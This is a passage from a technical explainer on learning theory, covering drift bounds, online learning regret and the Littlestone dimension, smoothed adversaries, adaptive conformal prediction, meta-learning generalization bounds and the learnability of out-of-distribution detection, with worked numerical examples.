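Giving weight to older observations reduces the sampling error but can increase the discrepancy. Suppose that no hypothesis's expected loss changes by more than 0.001 per step, and the learner weights the last s observations equally. The discrepancy is then at most about 0.0005s. For a single fixed hypothesis and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most √(1.84/s). The sum of these bounds is 0.43 for s = 10, 0.19 for s = 100 and 0.54 for s = 1,000. At s = 10,000 the bound is vacuous, so including too many old observations weakens the guarantee.

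The limit of 0.001 per step is an assumption. The discrepancy includes the loss at time T + 1, for which no data exist yet, so Kuznetsov and Mohri say that it can be estimated from data "under some mild assumptions". They split it into two parts. The first compares the weighted past with the most recent observations, and a learner can estimate it. The second compares the most recent observations with the next one, and the learner must assume that it is small. If emeralds were grue, the first part would be zero when estimated from observations up to the end of 2029, and the second would be as large as the loss allows.

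## What can be promised with no assumption about where the data come from?

Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound is useful only if the next observation resembles the most recent ones. Online learning theory needs no such condition, because it gives a different kind of guarantee. The learner makes a long series of predictions and finds out after each one whether it was right. For every such series, the guarantee limits how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best hypothesis in its class would have made.

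Theorists describe this as a game of T rounds. In each round, an adversary picks an input and a label and shows the learner the input. The learner predicts the label, possibly at random, and then sees the true one. The learner's regret is

(learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best single hypothesis in hindsight).

A class is online learnable if some learner's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T whatever the adversary does, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. The adversary may know the algorithm and react to its earlier predictions, as spammers do, but it doesn't know the learner's random choice in the current round.

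That last restriction is necessary. Suppose the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner follows whichever has made fewer mistakes, with ties going to "always 0". If the labels alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, then after 10,000 rounds the learner has made 10,000 mistakes and each hypothesis has made 5,000. Picking the hypothesis with the lowest training error works well for i.i.d. data but fails here. Every deterministic learner has a similar weakness, because the adversary can work out its prediction and choose the other label.

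### A million hypotheses

If one of N hypotheses is right in every round, the learner can use the halving algorithm. In each round, it predicts by majority vote among the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far, then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake by the algorithm therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. After M mistakes at most N/2^M are left, and the perfect one is always among them, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many rounds there are. With only x and x XOR y, the two rules from the pixel example, it makes at most one mistake, which can only happen on the first photo with a yellow pixel.

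If no hypothesis is perfect, the halving algorithm may discard them all. The exponentially weighted experts algorithm keeps them all but gives less weight to those that make more mistakes. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1, and each mistake multiplies its weight by exp(−η), where η is a learning rate. In each round, the learner picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight and copies its prediction.

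The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner has probability p of being wrong in a round, then wrong hypotheses hold a share p of the weight, and the total shrinks by at least a factor of exp(−ηp + η²/8). After T rounds it is at most N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected number of mistakes. It is also at least the weight of the best hypothesis, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that hypothesis's number of mistakes. Taking logarithms gives

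L − L* ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T·ln(N)/2).

For a million hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.105, so each mistake reduces a hypothesis's weight by about 10%. On any sequence, the learner makes at most about 263 more mistakes in expectation than the best hypothesis. If the best hypothesis is wrong 500 times, the learner is wrong at most about 763 times on average.

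The average regret is therefore at most 0.026 per round. The union bound gave a gap of 0.03 for the same number of hypotheses and as many i.i.d. examples as rounds, so for finite classes the guarantee against an adversary is about as good as the guarantee for i.i.d. data. This is not always true for infinite classes.

### Trees instead of point sets

The Littlestone dimension of a hypothesis class measures how many rounds an adversary can prevent a learner from inferring the next label. Its definition uses a complete binary tree with an input at each node and one branch for each label. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from root to leaf, some hypothesis in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters.

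A threshold labels every number below it 1 and the rest 0. For thresholds on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, for example, the tree starts with 2, and the next input depends on the label given to 2.

| Label of 2 | Next input | Label of next input | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every path has a threshold that fits it, so the class shatters a tree of depth 2. Shattering a tree of depth 3 would require eight different thresholds, and the class has only four, so the Littlestone dimension is 2. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold labels a lower number 0 and a higher number 1.

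An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make one mistake at each level of the tree by always following the branch that contradicts its prediction, and some hypothesis will still fit every label at the end. Littlestone also found an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than this when a perfect hypothesis exists. For each possible label of the current input, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the remaining hypotheses that give that label, and predicts the label with the larger dimension. After a wrong prediction, the dimension of the remaining hypotheses falls by at least one. If it did not, both groups would have the full dimension, and placing the current input above their two trees would create a tree deeper than that dimension allows.

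Thresholds on all real numbers between 0 and 1 still have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary starts at 1/2, picks the label with a coin flip, moves to the middle of the interval where the threshold can still lie, and repeats. Because the labels are coin flips, any learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds, while some threshold makes none. If the inputs were i.i.d. and a threshold determined the labels, the learner could place its threshold just above the highest number labeled 1 so far. In round t it would err only if the new number became the highest one labeled 1, which has a probability of at most 1/t, so it would make at most about 10 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds.

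The adversary needs extremely precise numbers for this. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, there are only about 4 billion different thresholds, and the halving algorithm makes at most 32 mistakes. But the i.i.d. guarantee doesn't depend on the precision of the inputs.

Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, note that the Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension and can exceed it by any amount. Some infinite classes have a finite Littlestone dimension. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, give the example of the class of rules that assign the label 1 to at most k inputs. A learner that answers 0 for every new input and memorizes the exceptions makes at most k mistakes. Blanchard and Kpotufe call such classes "somewhat contrived".

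### Sequential Rademacher complexity and the best possible regret

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari adapted Rademacher complexity to data that react to the past by putting the inputs on a tree. Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021), in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning*, give the definition for a tree z of depth n:

R(z) = expected value of the largest (1/n)·Σ ε_t·f(z_t), over f in the class.

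Each ε_t is a random sign, and z_t is the input at the node reached by following the signs ε_1 to ε_(t−1). The signs are therefore both the noise to fit and the directions through the tree. If every node at the same depth has the same input, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class is the formula's largest value over all trees.

Thresholds with outputs +1 and −1 have an ordinary Rademacher complexity of about 0.016 on 10,000 distinct numbers. But on the tree of repeated halvings, their sequential complexity is 1 at any depth, because for each path, some threshold matches every sign.

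For 0-1 loss, the minimax regret per round (the best learner's regret against the worst adversary) equals the sequential Rademacher complexity up to a factor of 2. This doesn't hold for every loss. In *A Combinatorial Characterization of Supervised Online Learnability*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) point out that some problems with many possible labels are learnable even though their sequential complexity stays large. They define a dimension that characterizes learnability for every bounded loss. Its trees have a branch for each randomized prediction the learner could make, marked with the label the adversary should choose in reply.

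For two labels, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2009 that the best possible regret over T rounds is at least of order √(dT) and at most of order √(dT·ln T), where d is the Littlestone dimension. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the logarithm from the upper bound, so the optimal order is √(dT). The class of rules with at most 10 exceptions is infinite but has d = 10, so its optimal regret over 10,000 rounds is about 316, ignoring constants.

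Their proof depends on when a sample still represents the whole stream of data if an adversary chooses each item after learning which earlier ones entered the sample. A navigation app faces a similar problem when it estimates traffic from a sample of drivers and then redirects drivers, which changes the traffic. For thresholds, the sample may not represent the stream. The adversary can make every later number higher than each item that entered the sample and lower than each item that did not, so that all sampled numbers lie below all the others. In a sample of 1,000 from a stream of a million, some threshold then has 100% of the sample below it but only 0.1% of the stream. Alon and colleagues show that if the Littlestone dimension d is finite, a random sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² items represents the stream to within ε for every hypothesis at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, however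 long the stream is.

A learner may use much less than the full capacity of its class. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, measure how much it uses by imagining two exchangeable candidates for each round's example and a coin flip that decides which one the learner receives. The swapping argument from the i.i.d. proofs then works within each round, given the history. If the updated learner's loss carries at most I nats of information about the coin flip in each round, the gap between training loss and loss on the unused candidates is at most 2√(2I). For I = 0.0001, this is 0.028.

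### Turning regret into a bound on risk

A regret bound concerns predictions already made, but if the data are i.i.d., it also gives a bound on the risk, through a procedure called online-to-batch conversion. The learner goes through the T examples once, keeps the predictor it used in each round, and then picks one of the T predictors at random. Each predictor was fixed before its example arrived, so its loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of its risk. The expected risk of the chosen predictor is therefore at most the risk of the best hypothesis plus the average regret. With a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this expected risk exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most 0.026.

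The conversion also gives a confidence bound with no term for the complexity of the class. If the learner errs in 5% of 10,000 rounds, then with 95% confidence the average risk of its predictors is at most 6.2%. The bound follows from a version of Hoeffding's inequality for the differences between each loss and its expected value given the past.

Dawid and Tewari use the same step for data from an arbitrary stochastic process. The risk no longer has a single value, so they replace it with the expected loss in each round given all earlier rounds, averaged over the rounds. They prove that a class is learnable under every process exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Assuming a stochastic process instead of an adversary doesn't make more classes learnable, because a randomized adversary also generates a stochastic process.

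Minimizing training error does succeed, however, for every class of finite Littlestone dimension if the learner sees the whole sequence first and then chooses one hypothesis for these average expected losses. In the example of the bag with two biased coins, the best hypothesis depends on the coin drawn, and the learner finds the right hypothesis for that coin.

### Adversaries with imperfect aim

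The adversary's strategy against thresholds requires it to place inputs in ever smaller intervals. *Online Learning* (2011) therefore considers adversaries whose choices are randomly perturbed, with thresholds as the motivating case. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies a version in which the adversary chooses a distribution for the input in each round, with density at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. The adversary may change this distribution every round in response to the past and may label the inputs as it likes. With σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d., and as σ approaches 0 the restriction disappears.

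For a class of VC dimension d, they prove that the best regret is at most of order

√(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) + d·ln(T/(dσ)),

up to further logarithmic factors, and give a nearly matching lower bound. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the expression is 386 for σ = 0.01 and 503 for σ = 0.000001. The Littlestone dimension doesn't appear in it.

The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite one. For thresholds between 0 and 1, a grid of a million evenly spaced values is enough, and the experts algorithm has a regret of at most 263 against the best threshold on the grid. If the best threshold overall lies between two grid values, it differs from its neighbor only on inputs in that gap. The remaining step is to show that no gap receives many inputs, even though the adversary reacts to earlier rounds.

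Haghtalab and colleagues do this with a coupling, which generates the adversary's inputs from a larger set of uniform ones. The coupling draws uniform points one at a time and accepts each with probability σ times the adversary's density at that point. The accepted point has exactly the adversary's distribution. With σ = 0.01, 1,382 draws per round supply all 10,000 inputs with 99% probability. The adversary's inputs are then among 13.8 million independent uniform points, about 14 per gap. With 99% probability, no gap contains 40 or more of them. Using the grid therefore adds fewer than 40 mistakes, for a total of about 300 instead of 5,000.

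The uniform distribution can be replaced by any fixed base distribution, but the learner needs to know it to choose the grid. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) proves that ignorance is expensive. For some classes of VC dimension d, any learner can be forced to make at least

(1/12)·√(dT(1 − σ)/σ)

mistakes, or T/24 if that is smaller, even when a perfect hypothesis exists. With d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is 83 for σ = 0.01 and 263 for σ = 0.001. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, prove a similar separation for learners that predict probabilities and pay log loss.

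Computation is another obstacle, because the experts algorithm has to update a million weights in every round, and this becomes infeasible for larger classes. Ideally, the learner could instead call an ordinary training routine that finds the hypothesis with the lowest error on given data. Hazan and Koren showed in 2016 that access to such a routine doesn't make online learning tractable against an unrestricted adversary, even for finite classes.

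*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can achieve low regret against a smoothed adversary with one call to the training routine per round. In each round, the learner writes the past labels as +1 and −1, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and runs the routine on the result. Its regret is of order d·√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors, which is within a factor of √d of the best possible. It doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or the number of rounds. If the labels alternate, neither constant rule leads by more than one after 5,000 rounds, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 71, so the learner's choice is almost a coin flip and the adversary can't predict it.

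*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) gives the exact restriction on the adversary needed for a learner to handle every class of finite VC dimension. There must be a base distribution such that regions with a small probability under it also have a small probability under every distribution the adversary may use. The relation need not be proportional, although it is for smoothed adversaries.

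If the condition fails, the adversary has infinitely many separate regions, each of which it can hit with some fixed probability, say 10%. It can then order the regions and play the halving strategy on them as if they were numbers, which forces mistakes in about 5% of rounds. With σ = 0.01, by contrast, it has at most 1,000 such regions.

A weaker condition may suffice for a particular class. For linear classifiers, Blanchard and Kpotufe show that the adversary's distributions are learnable if and only if thresholds are learnable after projecting the inputs onto any single direction. One algorithm succeeds in all these cases without knowing which distributions the adversary may use.

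### Learning any function at all

All the guarantees so far compare the learner with a fixed class. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2021) drops the class and requires the average error to approach zero whatever function produces the labels. This is impossible for some input sequences, so Hanneke looks for learning rules that succeed whenever any rule could.

Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, found such a rule for bounded losses, along with the exact condition on the inputs. For every way of dividing the input space into countably many regions, the number of different regions visited in T rounds must grow more slowly than T. If a process keeps entering new regions in, say, 20% of rounds, the labels there can be anything, and the learner can do no better than chance on them. I.i.d. inputs meet the condition, but inputs that include the date do not, because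 each day can count as a new region. No learner can therefore learn every function of the date, a class that includes "grue".

The successful rule is a small change to nearest-neighbor prediction, which copies the label of the closest past input. Blanchard shows that the unmodified version can fail on learnable sequences because a few misleading examples are repeatedly the nearest neighbor. The successful rule deletes each example after using it as the nearest neighbor twice.

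When losses are unbounded, a single mistake can add an arbitrarily large loss, and much less can be learned. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, prove that a process is learnable only if it has finitely many distinct inputs, and that memorizing the labels is then enough to learn it.

These results guarantee success only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, show that for every process some rule learns thresholds with an average error that approaches zero, but that no single rule does so for all processes, so a user would need to know the process to choose the rule. For stationary inputs, according to Hanneke's *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses*, one rule is consistent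 for all processes, however the labels depend on the past, even if the inputs are not mixing or ergodic.

### Prediction sets under drift

Sometimes a user can accept a set of possible labels as long as it contains the true one often enough. Conformal prediction builds such sets by scoring how unusual each candidate label would be and keeping those that score below a chosen quantile of past scores. If the data are exchangeable, a set built for a 10% error rate misses the true label at most 10% of the time, but this guarantee fails under drift.

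Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restore a form of it by adjusting the target after every round. If α is the desired error rate and α_t the rate used to build the set in round t, then

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ·(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t and makes the next set larger, while a hit makes it slightly smaller.

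The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. When α_t falls below 0 the set includes every label and can't miss, and when it rises above 1 the set is empty and must miss. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the share of misses over T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

With α = α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.018, so the sets contain the true label in between 88.2% and 91.8% of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.18. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets fluctuate more.

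A method could satisfy the same guarantee by ignoring the inputs and returning every label in nine rounds out of ten and none in the tenth. The misses can also cluster without violating the bound, for example among one group of patients or in the week after a sudden change. Whether the sets are informative depends on the scores and the data, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

### What low regret leaves open

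A learner with low regret can still have a high error rate. If the best of a million hypotheses is wrong in 4,000 of 10,000 rounds, the bound allows 4,263 mistakes. Dawid and Tewari stress that regret compares the learner with the best fixed hypothesis, not the best sequence of hypotheses. If all labels are 1 for 5,000 rounds and 0 for the next 5,000, the hypotheses "always 0" and "always 1" are each wrong half of the time, so a learner that guesses at random has no expected regret against them.

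A larger class can help. Over 10,000 rounds, there are 20,000 ways to follow one of these two rules and switch to the other at most once. Treating each way as an expert gives a regret bound of 223 against the best one, which makes no mistakes. The bound grows with the number of switches allowed and becomes vacuous if the right rule can change in every round.

Regret is also a total, so you can infer little from it about any particular round. The 263 extra mistakes may all fall in the same week or on the most important cases. The bound assumes that no single loss exceeds 1 and that the game continues after every mistake, which isn't true if some mistakes are irreversible.

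When the learner's decisions affect the data, even regret can be misleading. In the example of the lender who rewards Oxfords, regret compares the lender's rule with other rules on the applicants who came, all wearing Oxfords. It doesn't account for the better information the lender would have had if shoes had never affected a decision.

Above all, the learner needs feedback. If the labels stop before the first yellow pixel appears, it cannot determine whether x or x XOR y is right.

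Hanneke's results distinguish learners by the feedback they receive. An inductive learner fixes its predictor once the labeled data end, a self-adaptive learner keeps adjusting to unlabeled inputs, and an online learner receives labels indefinitely. A single self-adaptive rule succeeds under every process for which self-adaptive learning is possible, but no inductive rule does the same for inductive learning. A model whose weights stay fixed after training is an inductive learner, and regret bounds for its training period don't cover its predictions after training.

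## Does learning many tasks guarantee performance on a new one?

A learner may get only a few labeled examples of a new task, but earlier tasks may have taught it how to use them. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) introduced the standard model of this setting. A task is a distribution of labeled examples, such as faces labeled by whether they belong to a particular person. A task environment is a probability distribution over tasks. The learner receives n examples of each of T tasks drawn independently from the environment.

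From the data on many tasks, the learner chooses a hypothesis class instead of a single hypothesis, and for each later task it picks a hypothesis from that class. Invariance methods, by contrast, look for one rule that works in every environment. The class should contain an accurate hypothesis for most tasks but be small enough that the learner can find that hypothesis from a few examples. A common choice is a set of shared features with a simple predictor for each task. In one experiment Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

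### Too few tasks, or too few examples of each

Luck can mislead this learner at two levels. The tasks may be unrepresentative of the environment, and the examples may be unrepresentative of their task. Finite classes show how each enters the bound. Suppose the learner chooses among one million classes with 1,000 hypotheses each. For any one class, the lowest risks it allows on the T tasks are i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1. The union bound therefore applies with tasks in place of examples, and at 95% confidence the gap due to seeing few tasks is at most

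√[(ln(2,000,000) + ln(20)) / 2T].

This is 0.30 for 100 tasks and 0.03 for 10,000.

Within the tasks, the learner picks a class and then one hypothesis per task, which allows 1,000,000 × 1,000^T combinations. Each combination has an average loss over nT independent examples, so the gap due to seeing few examples is at most

√[(ln(1,000) + (ln(2,000,000) + ln(20))/T) / 2n].

With 100 tasks and 1,000 examples of each, this is 0.06. More examples per task would reduce the 0.06 but not the 0.30.

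The term for searching among classes is divided by T because all the tasks contribute to that search. A learner with only one task would have to search all one billion hypotheses, and 1,000 examples would give it a gap of 0.11. A learner that has already chosen the class using earlier tasks needs only about 430 examples of a new task for the same gap.

Baxter proves similar bounds for infinite classes. For a neural network with W weights that computes k features, the bounds require the number of tasks, T, to be of order W/ε² and the number of examples per task to be of order (k + W/T)/ε², ignoring logarithms. If W = 10,000 and k = 10, k + W/T is 10,010 for one task, 110 for 100 tasks and 11 for 10,000 tasks. But the number of tasks required is very large, of order one million for ε = 0.1.

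The guarantee also applies only to the average over tasks. If the lowest risk averages 5% across tasks, it may still be 50% on up to 10% of new tasks, and the bound doesn't identify which ones.

### Why more examples can't replace more tasks

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, prove a bound with one term of order 1/√T and one of order 1/√n, for T tasks with n examples each. They explain why increasing n can't remove the 1/√T term in general. Suppose every task in the environment consists of a single example that repeats forever. Then increasing n adds no information, and the learner effectively has T examples of one ordinary task, much like the earlier sample of 100 photographs copied 100 times.

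They also compare shared learning with learning each task alone. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and each task is to tell which side of a flat boundary an input is on. All the boundaries depend on the same few directions. With a million dimensions and 50,000 examples, any method that learns a task alone and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates has an error rate of at least about 31%, with 95% probability. If the boundaries depend on only two directions and the number of tasks is unlimited, shared learning has an average error of at most about 18%. With a finite number of tasks, the bound has a second term, which shrinks to the size of the first only at about 100 billion tasks.

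### A bound that uses every example

Better bounds need stronger assumptions than i.i.d. tasks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assume the following for their main result:

- Each label is a weighted sum of k features plus noise, and each feature is a weighted sum of the d inputs. All tasks share the features, but each has its own k weights.
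- In every direction, the inputs of each training task vary at least c times as much as those of the new task.
- The weight vectors of the training tasks cover all k directions about equally.
- The new task's weights come from a distribution that favors no direction much more than the others. Without this assumption, the bound grows by a factor of at most k.

The learner first fits the features and all the task weights together, by least squares. It then freezes the features and fits only k weights to m examples of the new task. If T is at least 2k, n is well above d and m is well above k, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected excess risk is at most a constant times

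σ²·[k·d·ln(κn)/(c·n·T) + (k + ln(1/δ))/m].

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest input variance in any direction, over all training tasks. The first denominator contains the product nT because the learner pools all the training examples, so doubling n helps about as much as doubling T. The environment of single-example tasks doesn't contradict this, because one repeated input can't vary in every direction.

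Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10 features, 100 training tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 100 examples of the new task. With σ² = c = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. Ordinary regression on the new task alone has an excess risk of order d/m, so it would need about 9,000 examples instead of 100 to match this bound. Only the new task needs less data, because each training task already has enough examples to be learned alone.

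### Task diversity

The assumption about weight vectors is essential, because training can't reveal a feature that no training task uses. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, generalize it to other kinds of predictor and loss. They compare the true features with any alternative that the learner might choose. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every alternative,

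extra loss on the worst new task ≤ (average extra loss on the training tasks)/ν + ε.

If ν is close to 1, features that work nearly as well as the true ones in training also work nearly as well on every new task considered. If ν is close to 0, such features can do much worse than the true ones on a new task.

For linear predictors, ν is, up to a constant, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of w·wᵀ over the training tasks, where w is a task's weight vector. The table gives this eigenvalue for two features and weight vectors of length 1.

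| Training tasks | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Half use only feature A, half only feature B | 0.5 |
| 99% use only A, 1% only B | 0.01 |
| All use mostly A, with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 on B | 0.01 |
| All use only A | 0 |

In the last row, features that leave out B fit every training task perfectly, so no amount of data on those tasks prepares the learner for a task that depends on B. The third row shows that the learner can also gain little information about B from many tasks if they are nearly the same.

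For yes-or-no labels and logistic regression, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the excess risk by

(1/ν)·[√(dk²/(nT)) + √(k/n)] + √(k/m),

up to constants and logarithms. This is much looser than the bound for squared loss. For the numbers in the regression example, the part with 1/ν alone is about 3.5 even if the tasks are as diverse as possible, whereas always predicting 50% has a loss of only 0.69. It takes more data per task, or fewer features, for this bound to say anything.

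If the training tasks are diverse enough, the guarantee doesn't require the new task to be a random draw. The new task can be any combination of the shared features with weights of limited size, including one that the training environment would almost never produce. Tripuraneni and colleagues still require its inputs to have the same distribution as those of the training tasks. It is also hard to check whether the training tasks are diverse enough, because the learner can measure how well they cover the features it found but can't tell whether it missed one.

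### Bounds that depend on the learner's choices

The bounds so far must hold for every set of features the learner might have chosen. PAC-Bayes bounds instead depend on how far the data move the learner from its prior, the preference over hypotheses it started with. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2018) shows how to learn this prior from earlier tasks, so that the bound for a new task is tighter if its solution resembles those of the earlier tasks.

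The bound is the average training error plus a term for few examples per task and a term for few tasks. The term for few tasks is

√[(D + ln(2T/δ)) / (2(T − 1))],

where D measures how far the data moved the learner's distribution over priors from its starting point. Even with D = 0 and 95% confidence, it is 0.58 for 10 tasks and 0.20 for 100. But every term is computable from the training data, so Amit and Meir train neural networks to minimize the bound itself. Rezazadeh (2022), in *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning*, derives a version that shrinks like √(1/T + 1/n), which for 100 tasks with 100 examples each is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the sum of 1/√T and 1/√n.

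Information-theoretic bounds depend on how much information the learned parameters carry about the training data. Earlier proofs often bounded the gap between tasks and the gap within tasks separately. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) bounds both in one step and reports a rate of 1/√(nT) for T tasks with n examples each. With T = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001, compared with 0.11 for 1/√T + 1/√n. The rate leaves out the information terms, which can grow. In the environment of single-example tasks, the true gap doesn't shrink as n increases, so the information terms must cancel the apparent gain.

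### What no learner can avoid

*Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (Lucas, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds on error that hold for every learner. Suppose an environment contains 1,024 well-separated tasks, and the learner has unlimited data on 512 of them. The new task is one of the other 512, and each example from it gives at most 0.1 bits of information about which one it is. After 10 such examples, any learner's worst-case loss is still at least 70% of the loss from parameters that are off by half the distance between two tasks. This lower bound reaches zero only at 80 examples. In a related bound for the same environment, one example from the new task counts as much as 1,023 examples from the training tasks.

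Very few examples can be enough when the tasks are similar. Lucas and colleagues also study regression tasks whose coefficients vary around an unknown common mean. In the simplest case, each task is to estimate one number from examples with a noise variance of 1. Five examples alone give a mean squared error of 0.2. If the variance of the numbers between tasks is only 0.01 and their mean is known from earlier tasks, combining that mean optimally with the five examples reduces the error to 0.0095. If the variance between tasks is 1, the error is 0.17, so earlier tasks hardly help.

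### When the new task comes from elsewhere

In the same example, learning from earlier tasks can make the estimate worse if the environment changes. Suppose the numbers for the earlier tasks came from a distribution with variance 0.01, but the number for the new task is 1 away from that distribution's mean. The learner gives the five new examples a weight of only about 5%, so its expected squared error is 0.91. If it had ignored the earlier tasks, the error would have been 0.2.

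Baxter's theorem applies only when the new task comes from the same environment as the training tasks, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to tasks instead of examples. Suppose every photo in every training task has a red top-left pixel. Let x be a useful binary feature of the photo, and let y indicate whether that pixel is red. Then x and x XOR y work equally well on all the training tasks, and more tasks from the same environment would not help a learner determine which one works when the pixel is another color.

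Some transformers learn a task from examples in their prompt, without changing their weights. This resembles Baxter's model if we treat each training prompt as a sample from one task and the weights as what carries over to later tasks. In the 2025 experiments on the range of training tasks, transformers succeeded on tasks outside that range only if the range was wide enough. A guarantee for i.i.d. tasks can't explain this success. It is closer to what task diversity allows, but the theorems about diversity concern learners that fit a new predictor on fixed features, so they don't predict how wide the range has to be.

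Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, bound the effect of a change in the environment. Their example is a health app that learns from one population of users and then serves another. The learner has tasks from the old environment and at least some from the new one, and gives the old tasks a total weight of α. With losses between 0 and 1 and so much data that sampling error is negligible, the bound on the average gap between training loss and loss on new tasks reduces to

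α·√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old environment's data sets from the new one's. This is the average, over data sets from the old environment, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is there than in the new environment.

Suppose there are two types of task, which any data set reveals, and the learner relies entirely on the old tasks (α = 1).

| Share of type A, old environment | Share of type A, new environment | Bound on the gap | Largest possible change in average loss |
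|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 10% | vacuous | 0.90 |

The bound can therefore be informative even if half of the new tasks are of a type that the old environment never produced, because it allows for the worst possible loss on them. If the new environment contains no tasks of type A, D is infinite. Reducing α shrinks the effect of the shift, but the learner then depends on fewer tasks, so the sampling error grows. A user would have to know D to choose α well, and estimating D takes data from the new environment.

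## Can a learner tell when its guarantee no longer holds?

Every guarantee so far depends on a condition that can fail after training. A learner that detected the failure could decline to predict instead of making a mistake. But a learner could avoid all mistakes by always declining, which would make it useless, so a definition of success also has to limit how often it may decline. Theorists have proposed several such definitions, which differ in whether the learner receives unlabeled test inputs and whether it decides to predict or decline for each input separately or for the test set as a whole.

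### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the learner trains on labeled examples of familiar classes, such as cats and dogs. At test time, an unknown share α of inputs comes from some other distribution, such as photos of foxes. The learner has to classify the familiar inputs and flag the others, without seeing any unfamiliar examples or test inputs during training. Flagging a cat and accepting a fox both count as errors, so a detector that flags everything fails.

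Fang, Li and colleagues define learnability for OOD detection in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper. Their definition starts with a hypothesis class and a set of allowed pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The same amount must hold for every allowed pair and every share α.

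A learner cannot always tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when the two overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, with familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10 and unfamiliar ones between 8 and 18. A good detector accepts everything below 8 and flags everything above 10, but the region from 8 to 10 contains 20% of the inputs of each kind. The best detector accepts this region if 10% of test inputs are unfamiliar and flags it if 90% are. In both cases it misclassifies the rarer kind of input in this region, so its error rate is 10% × 20% = 2%.

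The training data look the same whether most test inputs are familiar or unfamiliar, so the learner has to accept or flag the region without knowing which case it is in. Its error rate is 18% if it accepts the region when most test inputs are unfamiliar, or flags it when most are familiar. Accepting half of the region gives 10% in both cases. Whatever the learner does, its error rate in at least one of the two cases is at least 8 percentage points above the best possible, and more training data don't change this.

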